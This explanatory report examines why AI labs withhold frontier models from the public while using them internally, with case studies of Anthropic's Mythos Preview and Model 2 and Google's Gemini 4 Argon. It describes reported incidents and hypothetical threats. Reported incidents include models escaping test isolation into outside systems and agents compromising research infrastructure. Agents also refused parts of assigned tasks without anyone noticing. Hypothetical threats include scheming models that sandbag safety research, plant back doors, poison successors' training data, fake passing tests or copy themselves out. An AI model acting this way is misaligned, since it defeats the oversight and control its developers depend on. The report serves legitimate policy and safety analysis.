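# Withholding AI models from the public while building and using them internally: what release decisions reveal about risk

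## What is the difference between withholding a model and not building or using it?

A company that develops advanced AI decides separately whether to train a model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to offer it to the public. Outsiders mostly see the last decision. When a lab (a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models) announces that a model is too dangerous to release, the lab may be giving up only the income from selling access, perhaps for a few months. It still has the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the trained model. It can train the model further, use it to write code and run experiments, and use it to help build the next model.

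Companies have withheld models since at least 2019, when OpenAI published a small version of its text generator GPT-2, held back the larger ones for fear of malicious use, and released them in stages by November of that year. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, for the news site Axios, that people inside both companies doubt whether their strongest models can ever be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources. Faisal (2026), summarizing that report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, writes that staff are debating whether to keep future top models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models, which is the only option that would prevent a stronger model from being built.

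### Three kinds of restraint

*Release restraint* means delaying, limiting or refusing public access to a model that exists. *Development restraint* means not starting, slowing or stopping the training of a model. *Internal-use restraint* means limiting what a lab's own staff and systems do with a model it has trained.

OpenAI provides examples involving release, development, and internal use. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a release to be delayed, testimony highlighted by the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run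 on hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model built for long-running work after finding problems during monitored use that its tests had missed, and later restored limited access.

Not building a model also rules out releasing or using it. But a lab that refuses to release a model has not committed to stop training it or to limit how its engineers use it.

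Labs' safety policies, their published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards, also separate decisions about release from decisions about development. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company began revising in August 2026, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Only the higher "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The policy can therefore bar a model's deployment while allowing its training to continue unchanged.

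### One model from plan to public

Suppose a lab is planning a new model, larger than anything it has made.

At the *decision to train*, the lab decides how much computing power and data to use. Restraint is most complete at this stage, because there is no model yet to steal, misuse or lose control of. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that labs should forecast what a planned model will be able to do and avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. Outsiders would probably not notice if a lab held back, because they can see data centres being built but not which models, if any, are being trained inside. Labs also have a commercial reason to keep quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists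 early knowledge of a new training run among the sensitive information that fuller disclosure could give competitors.

The next stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. AI Frontiers' commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) estimated that the cost of the largest runs was already approaching $1 billion in August 2025. The lab can stop partway or settle for a smaller model, and again it need not tell anyone outside. But from this stage on the model's weights exist, which makes training much harder to reverse than release. METR points out that taking a model off a public service ends misuse by outside users, and stopping internal use ends the risks of internal use, but stopping training leaves a trained model that somebody could steal.

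In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of a model's skill as an agent, meaning its ability to carry out long tasks with software tools, comes from this stage. The lab can pause training, cut the model off from the internet while it learns, or refuse to continue without evidence that continuing is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes this last measure, requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a top model continues. One of OpenAI's reasons for tight controls is that training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

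*Testing* overlaps with training and continues after it. Evaluators check whether the model can do dangerous things and whether it behaves as its developers intend. The lab's main way to exercise restraint at this stage is through timing, since it can require results before its staff start using the model or only before the public does. A test run after months of internal use cannot prevent anything that went wrong in those months. Charnock and colleagues cite the 24 hours of alignment stress-testing that Anthropic set aside before wide internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, which was then unreleased. The outsiders who learn something at this stage are mostly those the lab invites in. METR, for example, got access in early 2026 to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Occasionally, a test also harms an outsider. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity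 test, OpenAI models broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI treats internal deployment, when its staff start using a model, as a significant step. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, isolation provides most of the protection. Once employees use the model for real tasks, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. From then on, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring.

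A lab using a model internally can decide who may use it and on which tasks, how long it may run without a person checking, whether a human expert reviews its changes to the code that trains future models, and which systems it may never touch. The lab can also be lax about most of these. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model launch training runs or modify other systems. They add that internal systems tend to change continuously, without version numbers or launch dates, so it can be hard to say when internal deployment began. Almost nobody outside the lab would notice it. After a release, they point out, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce information whether the company likes it or not. The main exception to this lack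 of outside information about internal use is California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

In a *limited release*, a lab gives chosen partners access to a model. OpenAI, for example, offers stronger capabilities to vetted security specialists through its Daybreak programme and to vetted life scientists through Rosalind. The lab chooses the partners and controls what the model will do for them. Partners can judge the model's abilities for themselves, within the terms they signed, but everyone else knows only what the lab or the partners choose to tell them.

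After *public release*, people with no ties to the lab can examine the model. The lab publishes a system card, a document on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and within days users find faults that are not in the card. The lab can still limit what the model will answer, or withdraw it, unless it has published the weights.

Outsiders learn most about a model when it is released, after the lab has already made the decisions that shape its successors. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because the systems a lab uses for its own research affect which products exist later, and how soon.

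### The internal-public gap

The *internal-public gap* is the difference in capability between a lab's best internal model and its best publicly available one. Ordinary testing and refinement can create this gap without any special restraint by the lab. According to AI Frontiers, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies while staff test and refine them before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

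A gap between a lab's internal and public models is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the lab is holding back out of caution. Withholding models while continuing to develop new ones widens the gap. If a lab withholds a model and spends six months using it to build a successor, it ends up two models ahead of the public. A lab that stopped training but kept releasing the models it had would soon have no gap. Faisal's summary of the Axios report suggests that the gap is now large at both Anthropic and OpenAI, since the sources described internal systems far more capable than anything on sale.

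The gap also depends on how a lab runs its models. The same weights can achieve more with more computing power per answer, which is why Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose the share of their internal computing that goes to internally deployed models. OpenAI describes 10,000 agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is a larger set-up than its public services normally use. A lab could release its best model in full and still do things with it that no customer could afford.

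### What counts as internal deployment

Researchers define internal deployment in two ways. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use a similar definition. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and count any model that a lab uses for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the lab's research, development or infrastructure. These tasks are AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that all of this runs on.

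The two definitions give different answers as soon as anyone outside gets access. Suppose the imaginary model has been writing the lab's training code for three months when the lab opens it to a dozen partner companies. Under the exclusive definition, its internal deployment ends that day, even though it has the same permissions and makes the same edits, and the same few people check them. Charnock and colleagues argue that for most concerns, a model's availability outside the lab is unimportant, because the public's interest in how much autonomy it has, and under what controls, stays the same.

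The narrower definition has some merit, because a model that nobody outside the lab can use is harder to assess, and if thieves took it, outsiders would struggle to judge what the thieves could now do. Charnock and colleagues accept this and suggest a separate term, "unreleased models", for such cases. That division suits a discussion of restraint better, since it separates whether a lab has released a model from what the lab does with it. Here, *internal deployment* therefore means a lab's use of a model for its own work, whether or not anyone outside also has access.

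### Two kinds of danger, and who has to judge them

"Too dangerous to release" can refer to quite different dangers. One is *misuse risk*, the risk that people use a model to do harm, for instance to break into computer systems or to get help making a biological weapon. Besides customers, METR also counts employees with their own motives and thieves who steal the weights.

*Misalignment risk* is the risk that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. METR's examples include an AI agent sabotaging further research or copying its own weights out of the company's computers. Either could happen during training or internal use before release, so withholding the model from the public would not prevent it.

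Rival labs, regulators and the public all have reason to ask what withholding a model implies about the rest of a lab's conduct. A rival wants to know whether its competitor has found a danger in building such models or only in selling them, because that bears on whether it should slow down too. Even then, the most optimistic lab may go ahead alone, a problem theorists call the unilateralist's curse. Regulators often have little other information, and it is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). METR objects that labs which develop models in secret and announce them only on release expose the public to risks without its knowledge or consent.

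## Which models have labs withheld from the public while using them internally?

The best-documented cases all date from 2026 and come from Anthropic and Google. In each, staff were already using a model when the company announced that it would withhold or delay the model's public release. OpenAI also slowed the release of a model, Astra, in the summer of 2026, but it paused training and staff use as well.

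### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model it had trained, and said that it would not put the model on general sale. Its staff had been using an early version for six weeks, since 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Internal use began after the 24-hour alignment review that Charnock and colleagues cite, the first such review Anthropic had held before wide internal use. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very strong, and the company wanted some assurance that it would not damage internal systems while working on them.

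Much of Mythos Preview's internal work was central to Anthropic's business. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the system card, describes heavy use for coding and data generation, and lists research, model training, security and deployment safeguards among the areas where staff had used the model. People interacted with it often in some of these settings and rarely in others. Anthropic called it highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days.

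Anthropic did not give the model permission to manage access controls, but conceded that it otherwise had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions under assessment. These included weakening safety research, planting back doors in code to help later models, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic judged the risk very low, mainly because it thought the model was unlikely to try and its monitoring would probably catch an attempt. The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes that would be unacceptable for a much stronger model.

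In the same assessment, Anthropic excluded from its risk estimate every route to harm that depends on outside use, because the general public had no access to the model. It kept all the routes that involve internal use and raised its rating for them slightly, to "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at hacking. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that it could find tens of thousands of flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. Mythos Preview could also write the code that exploits a flaw, which earlier models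 could not. These abilities can help both defenders repairing software and attackers breaking into it, and Anthropic did not want to give them to everyone at once.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of a judgment about what hackers would do with one set of its skills, not because a rule obliged it to. In a footnote to the system card, it wrote that the decision did not stem from its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It expected the catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it released the model to everyone. It also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially all available measures, while warning that the model's rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it was so capable. The card's abstract attributes the decision more vaguely to a "large increase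 in capabilities", so anyone who read only that far could easily have taken it for a verdict on the model as a whole.

Outsiders first heard of Mythos when human error and a misconfigured publishing system caused an Anthropic blog post about it to leak before the official announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the post, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Without the leak, outsiders would have had no reason to know during those six weeks that Anthropic was already using its strongest Claude model to help train models and secure systems.

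### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model a limited release, called Project Glasswing, with launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code for flaws. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers, perhaps including some with no commitment to safe deployment, to reach similar capabilities before long.

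The public had no access to Mythos Preview, and partners could use it only for cybersecurity work, while Anthropic's own employees could use it to write research code or generate training data. The scheme did not keep the model from competitors, since Google, which owns a rival lab, was a launch partner and could see for itself how good the model was at finding flaws.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said on 2 June that its roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic had worked with the US government, among others, before the expansion. In April, Axios reported, citing one source familiar with the plan, that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would offer it only to a small set of companies through an existing programme, Trusted Access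 for Cyber.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The restriction did not last long for models of this strength. On 28 May, when it released the less capable Opus 4.8, Anthropic said that it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and expected to offer models with Mythos-level hacking skills to all customers within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. In their system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained.

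Successors at the same level therefore arrived roughly two months after the announcement that such abilities were too dangerous for general sale. The abilities were no less dangerous by then, but Anthropic said the safeguards around them had changed. The April system card had already mentioned learning from Mythos Preview while the company developed "the next generation of general-access models" and safeguards for them. Mythos Preview itself stayed restricted. When Google limited its own new model that autumn, Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* still described Mythos Preview as open only to a small number of trusted organisations.

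This makes the April decision look like a judgment that the model was too risky to release at that point without better protections. Anthropic took the risk seriously enough to go weeks without selling its best product to most of its customers. By June, though, it was clear that the decision did not mark a limit Anthropic would refuse to pass, and even in April the decision did not restrain training.

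### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed its next internal models differently, in a 186-page risk report published on 14 August 2026. The report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from all of Anthropic's models, mentioned two unreleased systems called Model 1 and Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by an independent blogger, Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. Anthropic rated Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

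The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, it was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi equates to about one month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is newer and, by Anthropic's description, more capable than Mythos Preview, yet it scored lower. The test evidently measures something other than general ability, and Model 2 may owe part of its lead to training aimed at the company's own work, as thezvi also guesses.

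Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that employees used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) adds that the data was training data for AI models, so Model 2 was contributing directly to later systems. Model 2 had not been launched and, this time, had not leaked. The report covers events only up to 15 July, so this use was at least a month old when the public learned that the model existed.

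Outside accounts misstated Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, a summary on its monitor of AI incidents, attributes the decision to "increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks". The OECD labels the summary as AI-written, but a hurried human reader could have reached the same conclusion. In the same risk report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had also cited recent incidents in which its models, one of them unreleased, attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI was slowing Astra in the same weeks because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios put the rising risk and the unreleased model together in its headline, which made it easy to assume that Anthropic withheld the model because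 of the risk.

Anthropic's explanation was more routine and implied that it had never planned to launch Model 2. It wrote in the report, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally," and told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates as part of its standard research process and does not intend to release.

That statement also calls for caution, because it comes from the company and describes a habit more than a motive. It doesn't explain why Anthropic would withhold a model that beats its best product. Thezvi suggests that Model 2 could be too specialised for customers, too capable or dangerous to release, or something Anthropic would rather keep from competitors who might use it to speed up their own work. He calls these explanations plausible, but none has much direct evidence.

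Anthropic's later releases weaken the safety explanation. Around the beginning of September, it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and wrote in their system card that they had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any model it had released. The card also repeats the new, higher rating for alignment risk. So the concerns that supposedly kept Model 2 off the market did not stop Anthropic from selling two strong new models a few weeks later. Model 2 might still have had a defect or danger of its own, but the evidence for that is no better than the evidence that Anthropic simply built it as a tool for its own researchers, and Anthropic has at least said something close to the latter.

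Model 2 is therefore a poor example of a lab withholding a model because it is dangerous to release, although it looks like one at first. A lab that trains many experimental versions will always have some that it never sells, mostly for reasons unrelated to danger. With Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic withheld a model that customers would ordinarily have expected to buy, and explained at length why.

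### Google's cyber model and Gemini 4 Argon

Google adopted a similar arrangement in the summer of 2026, first with a small specialised model. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its cheaper Flash model tuned to find, confirm and repair security flaws. Only governments and trusted partners could use it, through CodeMender, Google's agent for fixing code. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reported that Google was already running the model on the code behind Chrome, Android, Google Cloud, Ads and YouTube, and that it had published neither selection criteria nor a date for general release. The results in the announcement from Google DeepMind (2026) may help explain why Google restricted access. Within two hours the model had found flaws in public programming interfaces that would let an attacker run code remotely.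 It also found a memory fault in a sensitive production service and wrote an attack on it that worked every time, despite standard defences.

In September Google brought this kind of access together in a standing scheme, the Fairwind Program. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) presented it as a way to give governments and trusted partners limited access to the company's cyber defence tools. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page describes checks on applicants that are meant to restrict the tools to defensive and research purposes.

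Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September, was the first of Google's new generation of models and larger than its earlier top-tier "Pro" models. Google at first gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity defenders. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, for the trade site Help Net Security, that this group received it without the restrictions on cyber tasks that ordinary users would face. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach", and Hürriyet Daily News reported that the restriction was meant to avoid misuse by hackers.

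Google was open about its internal use, as companies tend to be when it helps promote a model. Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, that staff had been trying the model "in recent weeks" and that many relied on it for their hardest coding and research problems. The article also mentions a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that some employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google called the report inaccurate. Either way, employees had been using the model for weeks while the company considered it unready for the public.

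Some figures for this use appeared two weeks later in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a news summary of the company's launch post. It reports that software engineers using Argon increased the code they submitted through AI agents by more than 35% and undid nearly a third fewer changes. The Chrome team finished months of restructuring work on a section of about 6 million lines in weeks. Other staff used Argon to make AI models run faster, including a 2.85-fold gain for one of Google's small open models. Google produced these figures and chose them for a product launch, so they probably make the model look better than it is. They still show that Argon was doing substantial engineering work inside Google, some of it on AI itself.

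On 13 October, Google made Argon available to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, ending a 13-day restriction. In its launch post, Google described the safeguards as its most comprehensive to date and reported that outside testers had unlocked less than 1% of the biological sub-tasks they tried. It also extended Fairwind to hundreds more partners, so vetted defenders kept a separate channel after the public release.

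The model "withheld over safety concerns" stayed withheld for only thirteen days, and there were signs from the start that the wait would be short. Kavukcuoglu's announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the model as "rolling out soon". Google told Mills that it would widen access after further testing, starting with paying subscribers. But The Express Tribune's *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the company had given no timeline, so outsiders on 1 October could not tell whether to expect two weeks or six months. Google also had a strong commercial reason to hurry, because it had scrapped the planned Gemini 3.5 Pro after missing a June date and had fallen behind both Anthropic and OpenAI.

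The short restriction looks like a cautious launch in stages. Google evidently saw enough danger from hackers to give defenders and government testers access first. The restriction is weak evidence for any stronger conclusion, and it doesn't show whether Google thought Argon was risky to use internally.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 an unreleased Claude model was behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. The proof suggests how wide the gap between internal and public models can become, which fits what sources told Axios that month.

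Withholding the model is weak evidence of caution, because Anthropic may still have been testing it or may never have meant to sell it. The model's ability to produce such a proof doesn't show that the company was afraid to release it, and the same inference did not hold up for Model 2.

### Delays that the government asked for or imposed

In June 2026 the US government delayed or interrupted access to models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that OpenAI would first offer the model to a short list of trusted partners, with the government "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Cybersecurity concerns prompted the request, which came out of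 conversations with two government offices, one for national cyber policy and one for science and technology. Stan called it the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

In June, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its publicly released Mythos and Fable models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The administration has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release, and Google took part in it with Argon.

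From outside, these episodes look much like Glasswing, with a strong model, a short list of approved users, and a concern about hacking. If anything, though, they suggest that the labs themselves were willing to release their models. Anthropic had already judged the risk acceptable when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the suspension reflected the government's disagreement. OpenAI was preparing a launch when the White House request arrived. It may have privately welcomed the delay or had worries of its own, but its compliance would have looked the same whether or not it shared the concern. As reported, neither intervention limited what the companies' own staff did with the models.

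Argon falls between the two groups. Google chose the restriction and gave its own reason, but it was also taking part in the government's process, which may account for some of the 13 days.

Models that a lab itself chose to withhold in 2026:

| Model | Outside access at first | Reason the lab gave | Use inside the lab | When outsiders learned of it | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Roughly 50 Glasswing partners, for cybersecurity only | Hacking ability | From 24 February: coding, data generation, model training, security | 7 April, after an earlier leak | About 150 more partners on 2 June; Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June |
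| Model 2 (Anthropic) | No customers | An exploratory model, never meant for release | By 15 July at the latest: coding, agentic work, data generation | 14 August, in a risk report | No plans for release; Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 around the start of September |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Governments and trusted partners | Access for defenders | By 21 July: finding and fixing flaws in Google's own code | 21 July | Fairwind Program on 2 September |
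| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted cyber defenders; early access for the US government | Misuse by hackers; need for a phased release | For some weeks before 30 September: coding and research | 30 September | General release on 13 October |

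## Why might a lab think a model too risky to release but safe enough to use?

A lab can consistently hold both views if it thinks the danger comes mainly from the people who would use the model. Releasing a model opens it to millions of strangers, some of whom will want to do harm. Inside the lab, only employees and contractors can use it, and the lab knows who they are and can read what they ask. The two views are much harder to reconcile if the lab suspects the model itself might act against its developers, because staff give it access to the code, data and computers with which it could do the most damage.

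### The case for using a model that is too dangerous to sell

The risk of misuse depends partly on how many people can use a model. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would use it to attempt a serious cyberattack. If a lab offers the model to 100 million people, it should expect about 1,000 of them to try. If only its 3,000 employees have access, the expected number is 0.03, even before the lab vets staff or logs their requests. The model is equally good at hacking in both cases. The lab can therefore refuse to sell the model and still let its engineers use it, which fits the reason Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos Preview.

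Mistakes are also easier to correct inside the lab. An employer can question an employee, read the logs and withdraw access the same day. With unknown customers, a lab depends on automatic safeguards, and some customers will work hard to get around them. METR criticises labs for concentrating on tests before release, but agrees that such tests can prevent many harms from misuse by outsiders, such as cybercrime.

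People also have to use a model before a lab can know how it behaves. OpenAI's staff found problems during monitored use that the company's tests had missed, and Anthropic included pilot use by its staff in its evidence that Mythos Preview was unlikely to attempt sabotage. But a small, closely supervised group can do this testing, so the need for it doesn't explain why people across a company would use a new model for months to write training code. METR recommends that labs at least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

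Labs may also withhold a model for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the cost of running a very large model for millions of customers or the wish to keep selling an existing product.

### Risks that are greatest inside the lab

METR argues that a lab can endanger the public merely by possessing or using a powerful AI model. Cars, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who ride in them, so carmakers crash-test them before selling them. METR compares powerful models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers have to secure long before anyone puts them to use.

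A misaligned model may be most dangerous while a lab is using it internally. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a lab gives research work to a model without knowing that the model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model might have permission to change code, run commands and use large amounts of computing power, and it might even replace some safety researchers. Over time, it could alter the systems that train later models, hide copies of itself and gather resources until people could no longer stop it.

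This scenario is still hypothetical, as its proponents acknowledge in Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026). Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous, consistent goals of its own, although the company had seen it take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks.

Less ambitious misbehaviour has already happened inside labs. OpenAI disclosed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that agents had compromised its research infrastructure in July, and that it had to temporarily shut down the service on which it trained models. At Anthropic, Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Neither case involved a model with a long-term plan, but they show that labs can miss what their agents are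 doing, which weakens the claim that internal use is safe because staff are watching.

Withholding a model also does little to prevent theft, because the weights sit on the lab's computers either way. Secrecy helps somewhat, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of. But a successful theft would bring back the misuse risk that led the lab to withhold the model. Someone who stole the weights of Mythos Preview would gain the hacking capabilities that Anthropic had declined to sell, and Anthropic could not monitor their use or cut off access.

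Employees can also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons, and insiders are not always few or well supervised. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. According to Benzinga, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. A company that withholds a model because the public might misuse it cannot assume that its safeguards work on employees and contractors.

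In the other scenario that Stix and colleagues describe, a company whose AI systems rapidly improved its own AI could gain economic and political power that outsiders knew nothing about. They suggest that, without checks inside the company, a small group or even one person could use such systems to mount a coup. This would require far stronger systems than Mythos Preview. But the danger comes from having a model that nobody else has, so withholding the model would increase the danger. This is one reason some people argue that delaying release can raise risk.

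The table roughly compares these risks at each stage, assuming that staff keep using a model after the lab releases it.

| Risk | Training | Internal use | Limited release | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outside users | None, since outsiders have no access | None, since outsiders have no access | Low if the lab vets its partners well | Highest, with unknown users at large scale |
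| Misuse by insiders | Limited to the few people who can run the model | High if many staff have access or safeguards are off | Continues inside the lab | Continues inside the lab |
| Theft of the weights | Begins once usable weights exist | Continues | Continues, and more people know what the model can do | Continues, and everyone knows what the model can do |
| Sabotage or escape by a misaligned model | Possible, especially when the model acts as an agent | Highest, with access to code, data and safety research | Continues inside; the model may also reach partners' systems | Continues inside; the model may also reach customers' systems |
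| A model's faults passing to its successor | Small until the model does research work | Highest, when the model helps build the next one | Continues while staff use it for research | Continues while staff use it for research |
| Concentration of power | Small until the model is useful | Highest while nobody else has a comparable model | Somewhat lower, as partners gain access | Lower, as others gain access too |

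### How one model could shape the next

If a lab uses an unreleased model to help build a stronger one, the first model can influence the second even if nobody outside the lab ever uses either.

One way model A could pass a bad habit to model B is through training data. If A has a habit such as pretending that failed code has passed its tests, and it writes some of the examples B learns from, those examples may contain the habit and B may copy it. Errors in training data do affect what models learn. Benzinga reports that a data bug taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. That case is not an example of one model corrupting another, and Anthropic said it caught and fixed the problem during training.

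In reinforcement learning, A might design practice tasks or grade B's attempts at them. If A rewards a shortcut, B learns to take it. Anthropic looks for faulty practice tasks before training starts, but admitted it had not caught all of them in time for Mythos Preview.

A might also write the code that trains and tests B. A mistake in that code could make B look safer than it is, and a scheming model could plant a back door for B to use later. Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of code changes among its safeguards. If the lab used A to review code that A had written, A could miss the same fault in review that it missed when writing the code.

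A could also affect B through safety research by doing poor work on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or by quietly changing the results of an experiment. Staff might then train B with safeguards they wrongly believed were effective. Anthropic treats slightly weaker work across many safety projects as a separate danger from an attack on one important project, partly because the signs would be different.

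Once B is ready, staff would probably give it longer tasks than A and check its work less often, because it makes fewer obvious mistakes. B would then help to build C. Stix and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop, in which AI systems use and improve other AI systems while people find the process harder to follow. The lab can still interrupt the loop, for example by discarding data that A wrote or by testing B with tools that A did not help make. That becomes harder if A helped make most of the data, code and tests, and if people no longer know which parts.

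A model would have to be scheming to harm its successor deliberately, but it could also pass on a bad habit or a coding error without any hidden purpose. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview sets "honest mistakes" aside, so its "very low" rating does not cover every way a model could damage its successor.

Anthropic thought deliberate sabotage was unlikely because it believed its earlier models were not good enough at deception to hide consistent bad goals during heavy use, so people should have noticed warning signs. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from its predecessor was unusually large. The argument therefore gets weaker when models improve quickly, which is also when labs have the most to gain from using them.

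For now, people still direct much of the research. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a model, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They warn that using a misaligned system of that kind to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also expect that China could steal the method for training it, and perhaps the weights.

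### What a lab gains by using the model itself

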